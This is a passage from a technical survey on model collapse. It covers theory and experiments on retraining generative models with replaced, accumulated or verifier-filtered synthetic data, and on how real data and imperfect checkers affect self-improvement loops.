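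Zenil's warning about a vanishing share of real data assumes that every round adds new errors of constant size. Under the t² schedule, the new errors shrink fast enough for the weakening pull toward the truth to still correct them, so the schedule does not contradict the warning. A vanishing share is therefore dangerous when the sample size is fixed, but not necessarily when it grows.

Zenil also counts simulator results and verifier-approved outputs toward αₜ, but the equations treat all of this as samples from P. A verdict on a proof is not a sample of human text, so the equations do not show how many verdicts could replace a given number of documents.

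### Accumulation without fresh data

Bakshi and Chakraborty also studied accumulation in their word-counting model. With sets of equal size and no fresh data, the error eventually rises toward a finite limit, which they show is at most (1 + π²/6)R₀. Adding up the variance round by round gives a tighter bound of (π²/6)R₀, with the same constant as in regression. If the synthetic sets grow, the limit is still above R₀, so accumulation keeps the error bounded but does not improve the model.

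*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a similar stability result for maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable. Under standard assumptions, accumulating data avoids collapse even as the share of real data vanishes, provided the sample size grows at least as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Some such assumptions are needed, because the paper also constructs models that learn correctly from enough real data but collapse arbitrarily fast once synthetic data is added.

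Bakshi and Chakraborty then proved a more general theorem about improvement. Suppose a known procedure generates a later data set D₁ from the real data D₀, with no other access to the truth. Averaging any estimate based on D₁ over many regenerations of D₁ gives a new estimate that depends only on D₀. If the loss is convex in the parameters, meaning that averaging two parameter settings never gives a loss above the average of their losses, the new estimate does at least as well as the original in expectation. In that case, any expected improvement from the synthetic data could also have come from using D₀ better.

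Estimating the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 is a simple example. The best estimate from n real values is their average. If a model generates m values around that average, the average of all n + m values is still correct in expectation but has a larger variance. Generating more values cannot fix this, because they are scattered around the estimate, not the true mean.

The theorem leaves some room for improvement in practice, partly because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. The theorem also guarantees only that some estimate from D₀ is as good, and finding it could take far more computation than ordinary training. One pass through the original data may not extract everything in it, which may be why accumulation gave equal or slightly lower test loss in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language-model runs. The theorem no longer applies if a checker with some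 information about the truth helps select D₁.

For loops that do get fresh data, Bakshi and Chakraborty proved a partial converse. If a model is the best available fit to a mixture of the true source and the previous model, it is at least as close to the source as the previous model was, for any α above zero. This assumes unlimited samples, and the model may not get any closer. Suppose the source is a normal distribution with mean 0, the only available models have mean 0 or 1, and the loop starts at 1. With less than half real data, the best fit to the mixture is still the model with mean 1, so the model never improves. A small share of fresh data improves the model only if it can move toward the source in small steps.

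### Other answers to the same question

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, asked how much synthetic data a loop can tolerate if it reuses the same real data in every round. Let λ be the amount of synthetic data divided by the amount of real data. They proved that retraining is stable if

λ(1 + Lε/c) < ½.

Here ε is the distance between the true distribution and the best model of the chosen type, c measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at that model, and L measures how much this curvature can vary with the data. (c is written α in the paper, but it is unrelated to the real-data fraction.) If the model type can represent the truth perfectly, ε is zero and the condition requires at least two thirds real data. When the condition holds, a model that starts close enough to the best one returns to it. If λ is 0.25 and Lε/c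 is 0.2, each round of retraining shrinks the gap to at most 43% of its previous size. This assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, the model stays near the best one.

Bertrand and colleagues point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. One of their image generators stayed stable with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. In the word-counting model, any finite λ is stable. If every round combines the same 1,000 real samples with synthetic ones from the latest model, the variance calculation used for the recurrence gives a limiting error of 1.33 R₀ with 1,000 synthetic samples, and at most about 1.5 R₀ however many are added. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) studies a similar model and concludes that training only on synthetic data always ends in collapse, while a loop with real data must limit its synthetic data to stay near its initial distribution.

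New real samples make a large difference. If the 1,000 real samples are new in every round, the limiting error falls from 1.33 R₀ to 0.67 R₀. One can lower it a little more by giving the real half of the data more weight. If w is that weight, the error approaches

R₀(w² + (1 − w)²)/(1 − (1 − w)²).

The error is smallest at w = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, where it equals about 0.618 R₀. He and colleagues proposed this rule, called golden-ratio weighting. Garg and colleagues found the same best weight for a regression model that has more parameters than examples and fits its data exactly. For ridge regression, which penalizes large parameters, they found that real data should get at least half of the total weight. These weights are for a particular mixture of new real and synthetic data, so they do not mean that 62% of a language model's training text has to come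 from people. In the word-counting example, the ideal weight lowers the error by only about 7% compared with equal weighting.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems much more pessimistic. It reports that collapse persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic fraction shrinks to zero, so even 1% can be too much. Most of this pessimism comes from how the paper defines collapse. A larger training set keeps lowering the error when all the data is real, but with a fixed share of flawed synthetic data, the error eventually stops falling. The paper counts this as collapse even if the remaining error is small. In the word-counting model, a share s of synthetic data from a source with squared error B leaves an error of s²B, which is one ten-thousandth of B when the share is 1%.

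The synthetic source in that analysis also never improves. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's loop, each new model becomes the next source, and with enough fresh data the source's flaws shrink each round. The two results are therefore compatible. The theory in *Strong Model Collapse* further predicts that larger models are harmed more by synthetic data until they are large enough to fit the training set exactly, after which the trend can reverse. The quality of the source also matters in practice. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a large study of a single round of training, found a pattern of degradation with textbook-style synthetic text but not with rephrased human text.

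In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo (2025) found that a single outside data point may be enough to prevent collapse. The result covers exponential families, which include normal distributions and coin flips. Suppose a model estimates a coin's chance of heads from 1,000 flips, simulates 1,000 new flips from the estimate, and repeats. Eventually it will simulate only heads or only tails, and then it can never produce the other side again. Adding one real flip in every round prevents the model from getting permanently stuck this way. Jangjoo shows that regularization or a prior, which is an assumption about the parameters that the data then adjusts, can also prevent collapse.

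A model can escape the trap and still be inaccurate. With one real flip among each round's 1,000, the limiting error is still about 334 times R₀, about a third of what it would be with no real flips. A prior that adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to every round also keeps the model producing both sides, but it can do worse in one respect. The average estimate drifts to one half, even if the real coin lands heads 70% of the time.

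Using several models does not remove the need for outside data. Zenil argues that models trained on one another's output also converge to a distorted distribution if the share of external data shrinks to zero, though perhaps more slowly than a single model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes such groups in linear regression. If all the models would perform comparably when trained on real data, whether one collapses depends only on its position in the network of which models learn from which. But if one model is much weaker, it can ruin any model that trains on its output.

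Papers also define collapse differently, and one loop can meet two definitions at once. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss repeatedly refitting a normal distribution to its own samples. The variance shrinks toward zero, which many researchers call collapse. The expected squared distance from the original distribution also grows without limit, because the mean drifts away.

| Source | Main assumptions | What counts as collapse | Real data needed |
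|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Linear regression; replace; equal sets | Error grows until the model is useless | With none after round one, error grows in proportion to rounds |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Linear regression; accumulate | Error grows without bound | The original data, kept forever |
| Bakshi and Chakraborty | Word counting; random mixture; old samples discarded | Limiting error above the first model's | Fresh samples in growing numbers for continued improvement |
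| Zenil | Imitation; new errors of constant size | Loss of variety or drift from the truth | An external share that stays above some positive number |
| Bertrand and colleagues | Good starting model; same real data reused | Model moves away from the best fit, in the extreme to a single output | Two thirds or more is sufficient, if the model type is perfect |
| *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* | Simple next-word model; original real data reused | Departure from the initial distribution | Enough to limit the influence of synthetic data |
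| He and colleagues; Garg and colleagues | New real and synthetic data in every round | Degradation over repeated rounds | A weight of about 0.62 in the basic case, and at least half in ridge regression |
| *Strong Model Collapse* | Regression; synthetic source of fixed quality | Larger training sets stop helping | A share that approaches 100% |
| Jangjoo | Exponential families | The loop gets stuck in a state it cannot leave | One outside data point, or a prior instead |
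| *When Models Don't Collapse* | Maximum likelihood; accumulate; regularity conditions | Estimates move far from the truth | The original data, with a vanishing share |
| *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* | Several linear models that learn from one another | A ratio of errors grows without bound | Depends on the network |

### A fixed target

All of these theories measure the distance from a fixed true distribution, so the best possible result is a perfect copy of it. Bakshi and Chakraborty acknowledge that this distribution may not be fixed, because language changes, partly due to model-written text. If so, the original data gradually goes out of date, and keeping it forever no longer guarantees a bounded error.

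For self-improvement, the larger problem is that the target can be wrong. Suppose that when people work out 17 × 24, 95% write 408 and 5% mistakenly write 398. A model then gets a perfect score only if it makes the same mistake 5% of the time. A model that always wrote 408 would have about 53 times the squared error of a first model trained on 1,000 human answers, and most of these theories would count the loss of the wrong answer as damage.

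A loop that retrained on its own answers without fresh data would eventually give the same answer every time. There is a 95% chance that this answer would be 408 and a 5% chance that it would be 398. Nothing in the loop favors the correct answer beyond its starting frequency, though a calculator could find that answer with one multiplication.

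## Theory: a checker in place of human data

If a model sometimes answers 398 to a problem whose answer is 408, a calculator can be used to reject the wrong attempts. Only the correct ones remain in the training data, so the next model stops making the mistake. The model still wrote all the text it trained on, but the calculator added outside information by determining which attempts to keep.

### What selection adds

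Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 30% of its attempts. It writes 1,000 solutions, and a perfect checker keeps the 300 correct ones. All the kept solutions are correct, so a model that imitated them exactly would outperform the one that wrote them. The KL divergence between the kept solutions and the model's own output is log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.74 bits per solution, and all of that difference comes from the checker.

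Without a checker, the same training has no direction on average. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, give a short proof. Let q(y) be the probability that the model assigns to an output y, and let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. Training on samples from the model pushes the weights, on average, by

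Σ q(y)∇log q(y) = ∇Σ q(y) = 0,

because probabilities always add up to 1. If a perfect checker removes the wrong outputs, the sum covers only the correct ones, and it becomes the gradient of the model's success rate. When Sumit and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for five rounds on its own unchecked answers to trivia questions, its accuracy on a separate test barely moved, from 57.3% to 56.7%.

The kept set's coverage depends on how the 30% is spread over the problems. If the model has a 30% chance on each problem, ten attempts at each produce at least one correct solution to 97% of them. If it always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others, the kept solutions are still all correct, but they cover only the problems it had already mastered, however many attempts it makes.

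### When the checker makes mistakes

Let s be the model's success rate, a the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts, and b the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The purity of the kept set, meaning the share of it that is correct, is

sa/(sa + (1 − s)b).

If a model writes 1,000 solutions, a fraction s = 0.3 of them correct, and a checker accepts correct solutions with probability a = 0.9 and wrong ones with probability b = 0.1, the checker keeps about 270 of the 300 correct solutions and 70 of the 700 wrong ones. About 79% of the kept solutions are then correct. Selection multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by a/b, so the kept set has a higher share of correct solutions than the model's original output whenever a is greater than b.

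| Model's success rate | b = 1% | b = 10% | b = 50% | b = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 79% | 44% | 30% |
| 5% | 83% | 32% | 9% | 5% |
| 1% | 48% | 8% | 2% | 1% |

*Purity of the kept set when the checker accepts 90% of correct solutions*

On harder problems, wrong solutions make up a much larger share of what the same checker accepts, because more of the solutions it checks are wrong. A loop that moves on to harder tasks therefore needs a stricter checker to keep its data equally clean.

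*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested how checker quality affects a small model that learns arithmetic. In the symmetric case, it measures quality as a/(a + b), where a and b are the rates at which the checker accepts correct and wrong outputs. This is 0.5 for random selection and 1 for a perfect checker. With random selection, a new model trained on 10 million synthetic examples did worse than the generator, despite having 50 times as many examples as the generator had learned from. The new model overtook the generator at a quality of about 0.6, where the checker accepts correct outputs 1.5 times as often as wrong ones.

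Over several rounds, the kind of mistake the checker makes matters as much as the number of mistakes. If its errors are random and each new model's success rate equals the share of correct solutions in its training set, the odds of a correct solution grow ninefold every round, and the success rate rises from 30% to 79%, 97% and 99.7%. But many checkers make the same mistake every time. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that reaches the right final answer, 45, although one of its steps states that 9 × 5 = 50. A checker that looks only at final answers will always accept this solution.

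Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and one kind of wrong solution, which makes up a tenth of all wrong ones. The first round keeps 300 correct solutions and 70 wrong ones, so the next model succeeds 81% of the time. Everything that model writes passes the check, so further rounds change nothing. A checker also doesn't guarantee qualities it doesn't test. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), a filter that ran the code raised the share of valid programs in the accepted data from 34.6% to about 90%, but after five rounds the models retained less of their initial performance than models trained without the filter.

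### Where a filtered loop ends up

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out the long-run effect of an imperfect verifier. They returned to linear regression under the replace rule, except that each later model trains only on the labels that the verifier accepts. The verifier has its own estimate of the true weights, c, which they call its knowledge center. It accepts a label y for an input x if

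|y − x·c| ≤ r‖x‖ + k,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x, r controls how selective the verifier is, and k allows for ordinary noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between c and the true weights. The model never sees c, only the yes-or-no verdicts.

These verdicts are enough to pull the model toward c. In a model with a single weight and every input equal to 1, the labels scatter around the model's own estimate, and the verifier accepts those within a window around c. The window cuts off more labels on the side away from c, so the accepted ones average closer to c than the model's estimate did. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the window extends 1 to either side, a small distance between the model and c shrinks to about 29% of its size in each round. With a window twice as wide, it shrinks to 77%. A more selective verifier makes the loop converge faster, but to the same point.

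One round of filtering removes part of the random error that the first model inherited from its limited real data, but adds some of the verifier's bias. Yi and colleagues proved that the new model beats the one trained on real data if the bias is small enough and the accepted set is large enough. Even with a perfect verifier and unlimited labels, removing the error takes several rounds, because each round removes only part of it.

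The model converges to c. If its distance from c shrinks by a factor ρ in every round, a fraction ρ²ᵏ of the initial squared distance remains after k rounds. Each round also adds sampling noise, but later rounds shrink that too, and it vanishes if the number of accepted labels per round grows without limit. Without a verifier, ρ is 1, so nothing pulls the model toward any particular answer, and the noise adds up as it did in Dohmatob and colleagues' analysis.

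Suppose the true weight is 10, the verifier's center is 10.2, and each round halves the model's distance to that center. A model that starts at 9 moves to 9.6, 9.9, 10.05 and then 10.125. Its error falls from 1 to 0.05 in three rounds, then rises toward 0.2, so someone who stopped after three rounds would think the loop works better than it does. With a center of 12, a model that started at 11 would get worse every round, because the model converges to the verifier's center, which matches the true weight only if the verifier is unbiased.

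Yi and colleagues found similar behavior in a generator of handwritten digits that started with 500 real images. A discriminator trained on up to 60,000 real images acted as the verifier, keeping the most realistic 10% of each round's output. With the strongest discriminator, quality improved quickly and then leveled off. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.56 for one trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker discriminators, quality leveled off sooner or declined. A verifier can therefore pass on much of what it learned from human data, but the experiment still needed that data to train the verifier.

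They also trained a small language model to summarize news, keeping the 12.5% of its summaries that best matched human-written ones. Scores rose and then leveled off over 15 rounds, while unfiltered training brought no clear gain. The model wrote only one summary per article, so the filter could discard a poor summary but not replace it with a better one of the same article. This may help explain the plateau.

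Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied an unbiased verifier, which accepts a label if it lies within a fixed distance of the true value. If that distance is small compared with the random variation in the model's output, the initial error shrinks geometrically over the rounds. However, when training updates only some of the weights, tightening the check lowers the error at first but eventually raises it, because too few examples survive. Too little variation in the model's output is also a problem, because the verifier then mostly accepts examples that the model already fits well.

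The amount of data per round also matters in practice. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that models trained on a constant amount of reward-filtered output first improved and then got worse. When the amount grew each round, performance changed more smoothly and mostly rose. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiers that are biased because each has access to only a small, unrepresentative slice of the real data, such as one hospital's records. Selection by such verifiers can bring on the collapse it was meant to prevent.

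### Filtering by the model's own confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, seem to show that a loop can work without an outside verifier. The model filters its outputs by its own confidence scores, and they proved that this alone can prevent collapse, even if all training data is synthetic.

Their stability result bounds the model's error and gives conditions under which repeated training does not degrade performance, but it does not show that performance keeps rising. Yi and colleagues address improvement, which in their model requires a verifier with more knowledge than the generator.

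The confidence scores also come from a source that the loop cannot change, though later models may drift. As Sumit and colleagues describe the method, the fixed base model scores several candidate answers to each prompt. The closest equivalent in Yi and colleagues' regression model is a verifier centered on the first model's own estimate. With enough accepted labels, the loop would return to that estimate and keep its original error, so it would neither collapse nor improve. This analogy is not Fu and colleagues' proof, but it explains how both theorems can be true.

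A confidence filter can still raise accuracy, as a majority vote does, by removing answers to which the model assigns low probability. In the multiplication example, it would remove 398 and keep 408. On a problem where the model's most probable answer is wrong, it would remove the right one.

If the scores come from a model that changes with the loop, the model can reinforce its own confidence. Sumit and colleagues tested a simple version of this loop, in which each round kept the more confident half of the answers. The model started out calibrated, but after five rounds its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. When each round kept a random half instead, the gap stayed within 0.3 points. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases. They ran the confidence test only once and present it as a warning.

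### The generation–verification gap

A model can serve as its own verifier to the extent that it recognizes correct answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this by the generation–verification gap, which is the average score of the outputs after filtering minus the average score before. For right-or-wrong answers, this is the purity of the kept set minus the success rate:

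s(1 − s)(a − b)/(sa + (1 − s)b).

At a success rate of 30%, a perfect checker gives a gap of 70 points, and the imperfect checker with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 gives a gap of 49 points. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) applies the same idea to majority voting. In the earlier example of eleven attempts, the gap is about 15 points at a success rate of 60%. At 40% it is about −15, so training on the vote would make the model worse.

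Song and colleagues measured the gap in models released up to 2024. On trivia questions, it was below one point for every model, probably because a model that has not learned a fact cannot recognize it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a grid is much easier than filling one in, most models still had no useful gap. One exception was the largest Qwen-2 model, which solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 points from filtering its answers by its own judgement.

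When they repeated the process on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. This is partly because training on approved answers removes the errors that the verifier can detect. The remaining errors are mostly ones it accepts, so b rises toward a in the formula. Song and colleagues also found that with a fixed verifier, the gap was smaller for stronger generators, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

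The gap would persist if the model's judgement improved along with its answers, but this does not seem to happen automatically. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that training a model to generate better answers did not make it correspondingly better at checking them, even on the same task.

The range of answers also narrowed. In Song and colleagues' runs, the model's average accuracy rose over the rounds, but the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts fell. This share fell with a stronger but imperfect model as the verifier, because the generator settled on wrong answers that the verifier accepted, but not when they used the true answers for filtering.

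One response is to train the verifier too. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) show a model the reference solution to a problem, which makes it a better judge, and then train a verifier to reproduce those judgements without the reference. They report further gains when they use this verifier in training the generator. The reference solutions are external data, so the method still needs outside information, which now enters through the verifier's training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* considers it an open question whether training a verifier in this way removes the circularity or only moves it.

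### The noise threshold in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also uses rejected attempts, but it has the same threshold as filtering. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed GRPO with a verifier that makes random mistakes. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 with probability a, and a wrong one with probability b. After GRPO's scaling, correct solutions score higher than wrong ones by (a − b)/σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The difference J = a − b is known as Youden's index. In the simplest version of their model, with one correct and one wrong kind of solution, the success rate s changes over time at the rate

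η(J/σ)s²(1 − s)²,

where η is the learning rate.

If J is positive, success rises toward 100%. If J is zero, success only drifts. If J is negative, so that the verifier accepts wrong solutions more often than correct ones, learning reverses and success falls toward zero. When J is positive, noise slows learning without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. Mistaken rejections also slow the end of training, when the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t².

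They confirmed the threshold by adding artificial noise to the rewards of Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks. Results from related tests are consistent with this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that peak scores fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when both error rates rose from 5% to 30%, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that wrong solutions did not increase with real but incomplete test suites.

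J can start positive and later turn negative, however, because a and b can change as the model changes. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their equation gives only the current direction of learning. In the filtering example, suppose the checker rejects a random 10% of correct solutions, always accepts one kind of wrong solution that makes up a tenth of the wrong ones, and rejects all other wrong solutions. J starts at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the first round raises success from 30% to 79%. After that round, every remaining wrong solution is of the kind the checker always accepts, so J is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Each further round multiplies the odds of a correct solution by 0.9, and success drops below 50% in round 14.

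### New tasks and new facts

Even with a perfect checker, a model eventually has little left to learn from a fixed set of tasks. Selecting correct solutions adds 1.74 bits per kept solution when the model's success rate is 30%, but only about 0.015 bits when it is 99%. Tasks that the model never solves add nothing, because there is no correct attempt to keep. In Rad and colleagues' equation with a perfect verifier, learning on a task with a 1% success rate is about 127 times slower than on one with a 50% rate. Continued improvement therefore needs a supply of new tasks that the model sometimes solves, and a checker that only accepts or rejects solutions does not provide them.

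Training against a checker may also leave the model less prepared for such tasks. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that if several methods solve a problem, the one the model already prefers will displace the others, because the checker rewards them all equally. A method lost this way on easy problems might have been the one a harder problem required.

A checker is also a poor source of facts. One with fixed rules cannot supply an election result, and even one that stores a fact can convey it only by accepting or rejecting guesses. Suppose a checker stores a company's newly assigned, random six-digit registration number. A model that tried the numbers one by one would need about 500,000 guesses on average, while a single sentence could provide the number's roughly 20 bits of information. A model with access to a live database would learn far more by reading the number than by having its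 guesses checked.

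## Experiments: retraining on replaced, accumulated and mixed data

The theoretical models above assume the best possible use of training data. Neural networks fall short of this, so each round of retraining can add errors that the formulas leave out. Experiments measure the combined effect, but most use small models or few rounds because every round requires training another model.

### The *Nature* experiment

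Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) published the best-known of these experiments in *Nature*, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They then gave the fine-tuned model the articles in blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and it generated a 64-token continuation of each block. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a new dataset of the same size, and repeated the process for nine generations.

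They measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. Models trained only on generated text did worse by 20 to 28 points.

In a second version, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles. Shumailov and colleagues call the damage minor. Their plot of average perplexity covers 32 to 42 for this version and 35 to 60 for the one without original data. The 10% came from the same articles each time, so it was not fresh data. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the 10%, because these models made ten passes through their data and the others made five.

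The generated text deteriorated over successive generations. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a muddled paragraph about church architecture. Given the same passage, the fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the team penalized repetition, perplexity doubled compared with the original runs. Later generations mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also produced some that it would almost never have generated.

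Part of this narrowing may come from beam search, which the models used to generate text. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing words at random, so it favors common phrases even without any forgetting. The loop was also not fully closed, because original articles supplied the prompts in every generation and the team used real validation text to choose a base model.

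This experiment shows collapse if the term means that models get worse, but not if it means that their error keeps rising. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in a 2023 version of the paper, perplexity rose, then fell, and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

### Replacing or keeping earlier data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether the damage came from training on synthetic data or from discarding the original data. They trained small GPT-2 and Llama 2 language models on the 470 million tokens of TinyStories. Each model then generated a synthetic dataset of the same size. The next model, again starting from random weights, trained under either the replace or the accumulate rule. In the main runs, it made one pass through its data.

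| Model | Round 1 | Accumulate, round 4 | Replace, round 4 | Replace, larger sets, round 4 | Replace, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| Same, low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – | 9.85 |
| Same, one fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 | 3.72 |
| Same fifth, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – | – |
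| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

*Loss on held-out original stories; lower is better*

Replacing the data made every model worse, and accumulating it made every model slightly better. By round 8 of replacement, the largest Llama 2 model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". The standard GPT-2 model's loss rose by about 0.19 per round up to round 4 and by about 0.09 per round after that. Ten rounds are too few to tell whether the loss would have leveled off.

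The harm from retraining can depend heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely words. At a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1, the model mostly produces its most probable words, so later models get little or no training on the rest. After ten rounds of replacement, perplexity reached about 19,000, compared with about 18 at a temperature of 1. But when the original stories stayed in the training set, the low temperature did almost no harm.

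In round 4, a model trained on accumulated data has four times as much text as one trained on replaced data, an advantage unrelated to the original stories. To control for this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data with purely synthetic sets as large as the accumulated ones. The loss still rose from 1.82 to 2.18. Larger sets account for about a third of the gap between replacing and accumulating in round 4, and keeping the earlier data accounts for the rest. The result is about the same with a fifth of the stories.

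The small gains under accumulation are weak evidence that a model can improve by generating its own training data. With a fifth of the stories, adding three synthetic sets lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28. Three passes over the same real stories lowered it to 1.99, with less training. This fits the earlier suggestion that accumulation helps partly because one pass does not extract everything from the original data. After three passes, adding synthetic data lowered the loss by only 0.12.

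The machine-written TinyStories are also an easy test, because their kindergarten-level language contains few of the rare names, facts and styles that a model trained on human writing would lose first.

### Molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other kinds of generator. The first was a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise. They trained it on 40,000 three-dimensional arrangements of atoms in drug-like molecules. Under accumulation, its loss stayed roughly constant for eight rounds. Under replacement, it jumped in the first synthetic round and then barely changed.

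The second model was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into short lists of numbers and rebuild the images from those lists. It makes new images from random lists. It was trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces. With replacement, the model eventually produced a single face over and over. Accumulation slowed the decline considerably, but the error still rose slowly with each round. The faces still differed in major features such as gender, but they no longer had glasses or accessories.

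The autoencoder could still rebuild details such as glasses and hats when Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave it real test photographs. They suggest that such details came to occupy a smaller part of the model's internal space, so random lists of numbers rarely produced them. This matters for any self-training loop because only what a model generates enters the next round's synthetic data.

The face experiment shows that keeping the original data does not guarantee constant quality. This does not contradict the theoretical bound for accumulation, because that bound holds for linear regression and the error might have leveled off later. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Martínez and colleagues, in which an image generator deteriorated quickly even though data accumulated. That seems to have happened only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the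 whole existing collection. At that rate, the original data's share falls by two thirds every round and is below half a percent after five rounds. If each round instead added a set the same size as the original data, the share after five rounds would be a sixth.

### Accumulating data on a fixed budget

Under full accumulation, the hundredth model trains on a hundred times as much data as the first. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) studied a rule that needs less compute, in which all real and synthetic data goes into a growing pool but each model trains on a fixed-size random sample of it.

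They first checked that the earlier result held in another setting. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a family of Google language models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, an instruction-following dataset. Over ten rounds, models of all three sizes collapsed when the data was replaced but not when it was accumulated. These models are far larger than those trained on TinyStories, although fine-tuning changes a pretrained model much less than training from scratch would.

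For a normal distribution that a model repeatedly fits to its own accumulated samples, they found the exact outcome. If each round adds n samples, the expected variance approaches the original variance times

sin(π/√n)/(π/√n).

With 100 samples per round, the distribution keeps 98% of its variance forever, and with 10 it keeps 84%, compared with none under replacement.

Kazdan and colleagues then tested the fixed budget in five settings, including Gemma 2 fine-tuning and pretraining on TinyStories. In each, the loss on real data was lower than under replacement but higher than under full accumulation, and it usually leveled off. They describe this in the abstract of the published version as "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation".

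The higher plateau is consistent with the word-counting model, where randomly sampling the pool adds to the error from generating the synthetic text. If the sets are equal and large, the variance calculation used earlier gives a limiting error of (π²/2 − 2)R₀, or about 2.9 R₀, compared with about 1.6 R₀ when every model trains on the whole pool. The error stays bounded because each new set is a smaller share of the pool than the one before.

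The experiments also suggest that the value of synthetic data depends on how much real data there is. Kazdan and colleagues found that adding a small amount of synthetic data lowered the loss when they had little real data, but any amount raised it when they had plenty. Accumulated synthetic data also sometimes lowered the loss on new real data in kernel density estimation, a method that places a small bump of probability around every data point. The synthetic points filled gaps between the original points, which smoothed the original data but added no new observations.

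### Is replacement realistic?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming papers on model collapse make an implausible assumption, that developers discard existing data after training each model. The training sets for three successive generations of Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. Developers have also become better at filtering data, and new synthetic text is added to the old human text instead of replacing it. Under these conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues do not expect the average loss of future models to rise without limit, but they consider it an open question whether the share of real data will approach zero.

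They add that even guaranteed collapse may take too long to matter. In a word-counting loop with no outside data, the expected number of rounds before the model produces only one outcome is proportional to

D × H,

where D is the number of samples per round and H is the entropy of the original distribution. With something like a quadrillion tokens of public text, this would take trillions of models. However, the formula covers only sampling error in a model that fits its sample exactly. With 470 million tokens per round, GPT-2's loss on TinyStories rose by 0.58 in just three rounds of replacement, so the formula says little about how soon a real network will deteriorate.

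The objection that replacement is unrealistic is strong for models trained on the public web, but weaker for self-training loops that developers build deliberately, which can easily discard old data. In reinforcement learning, developers normally train a model on its latest attempts and then discard them, because older attempts no longer reflect what the model does. Replacement is therefore a fair description of many such loops, and they need some other source of correction, such as a verifier.

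Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose rare material, though they can't say how much or how quickly. Average loss can hide this damage. Suppose 1% of text consists of rare dialects and obscure subjects, and a model's loss on it doubles from 4 to 8. The average loss rises by only 0.04, which a small improvement on ordinary text would cancel. Most of the experiments above measure average loss, so they could easily miss such damage. In the CelebA experiment, the researchers noticed the missing glasses by looking at the pictures.

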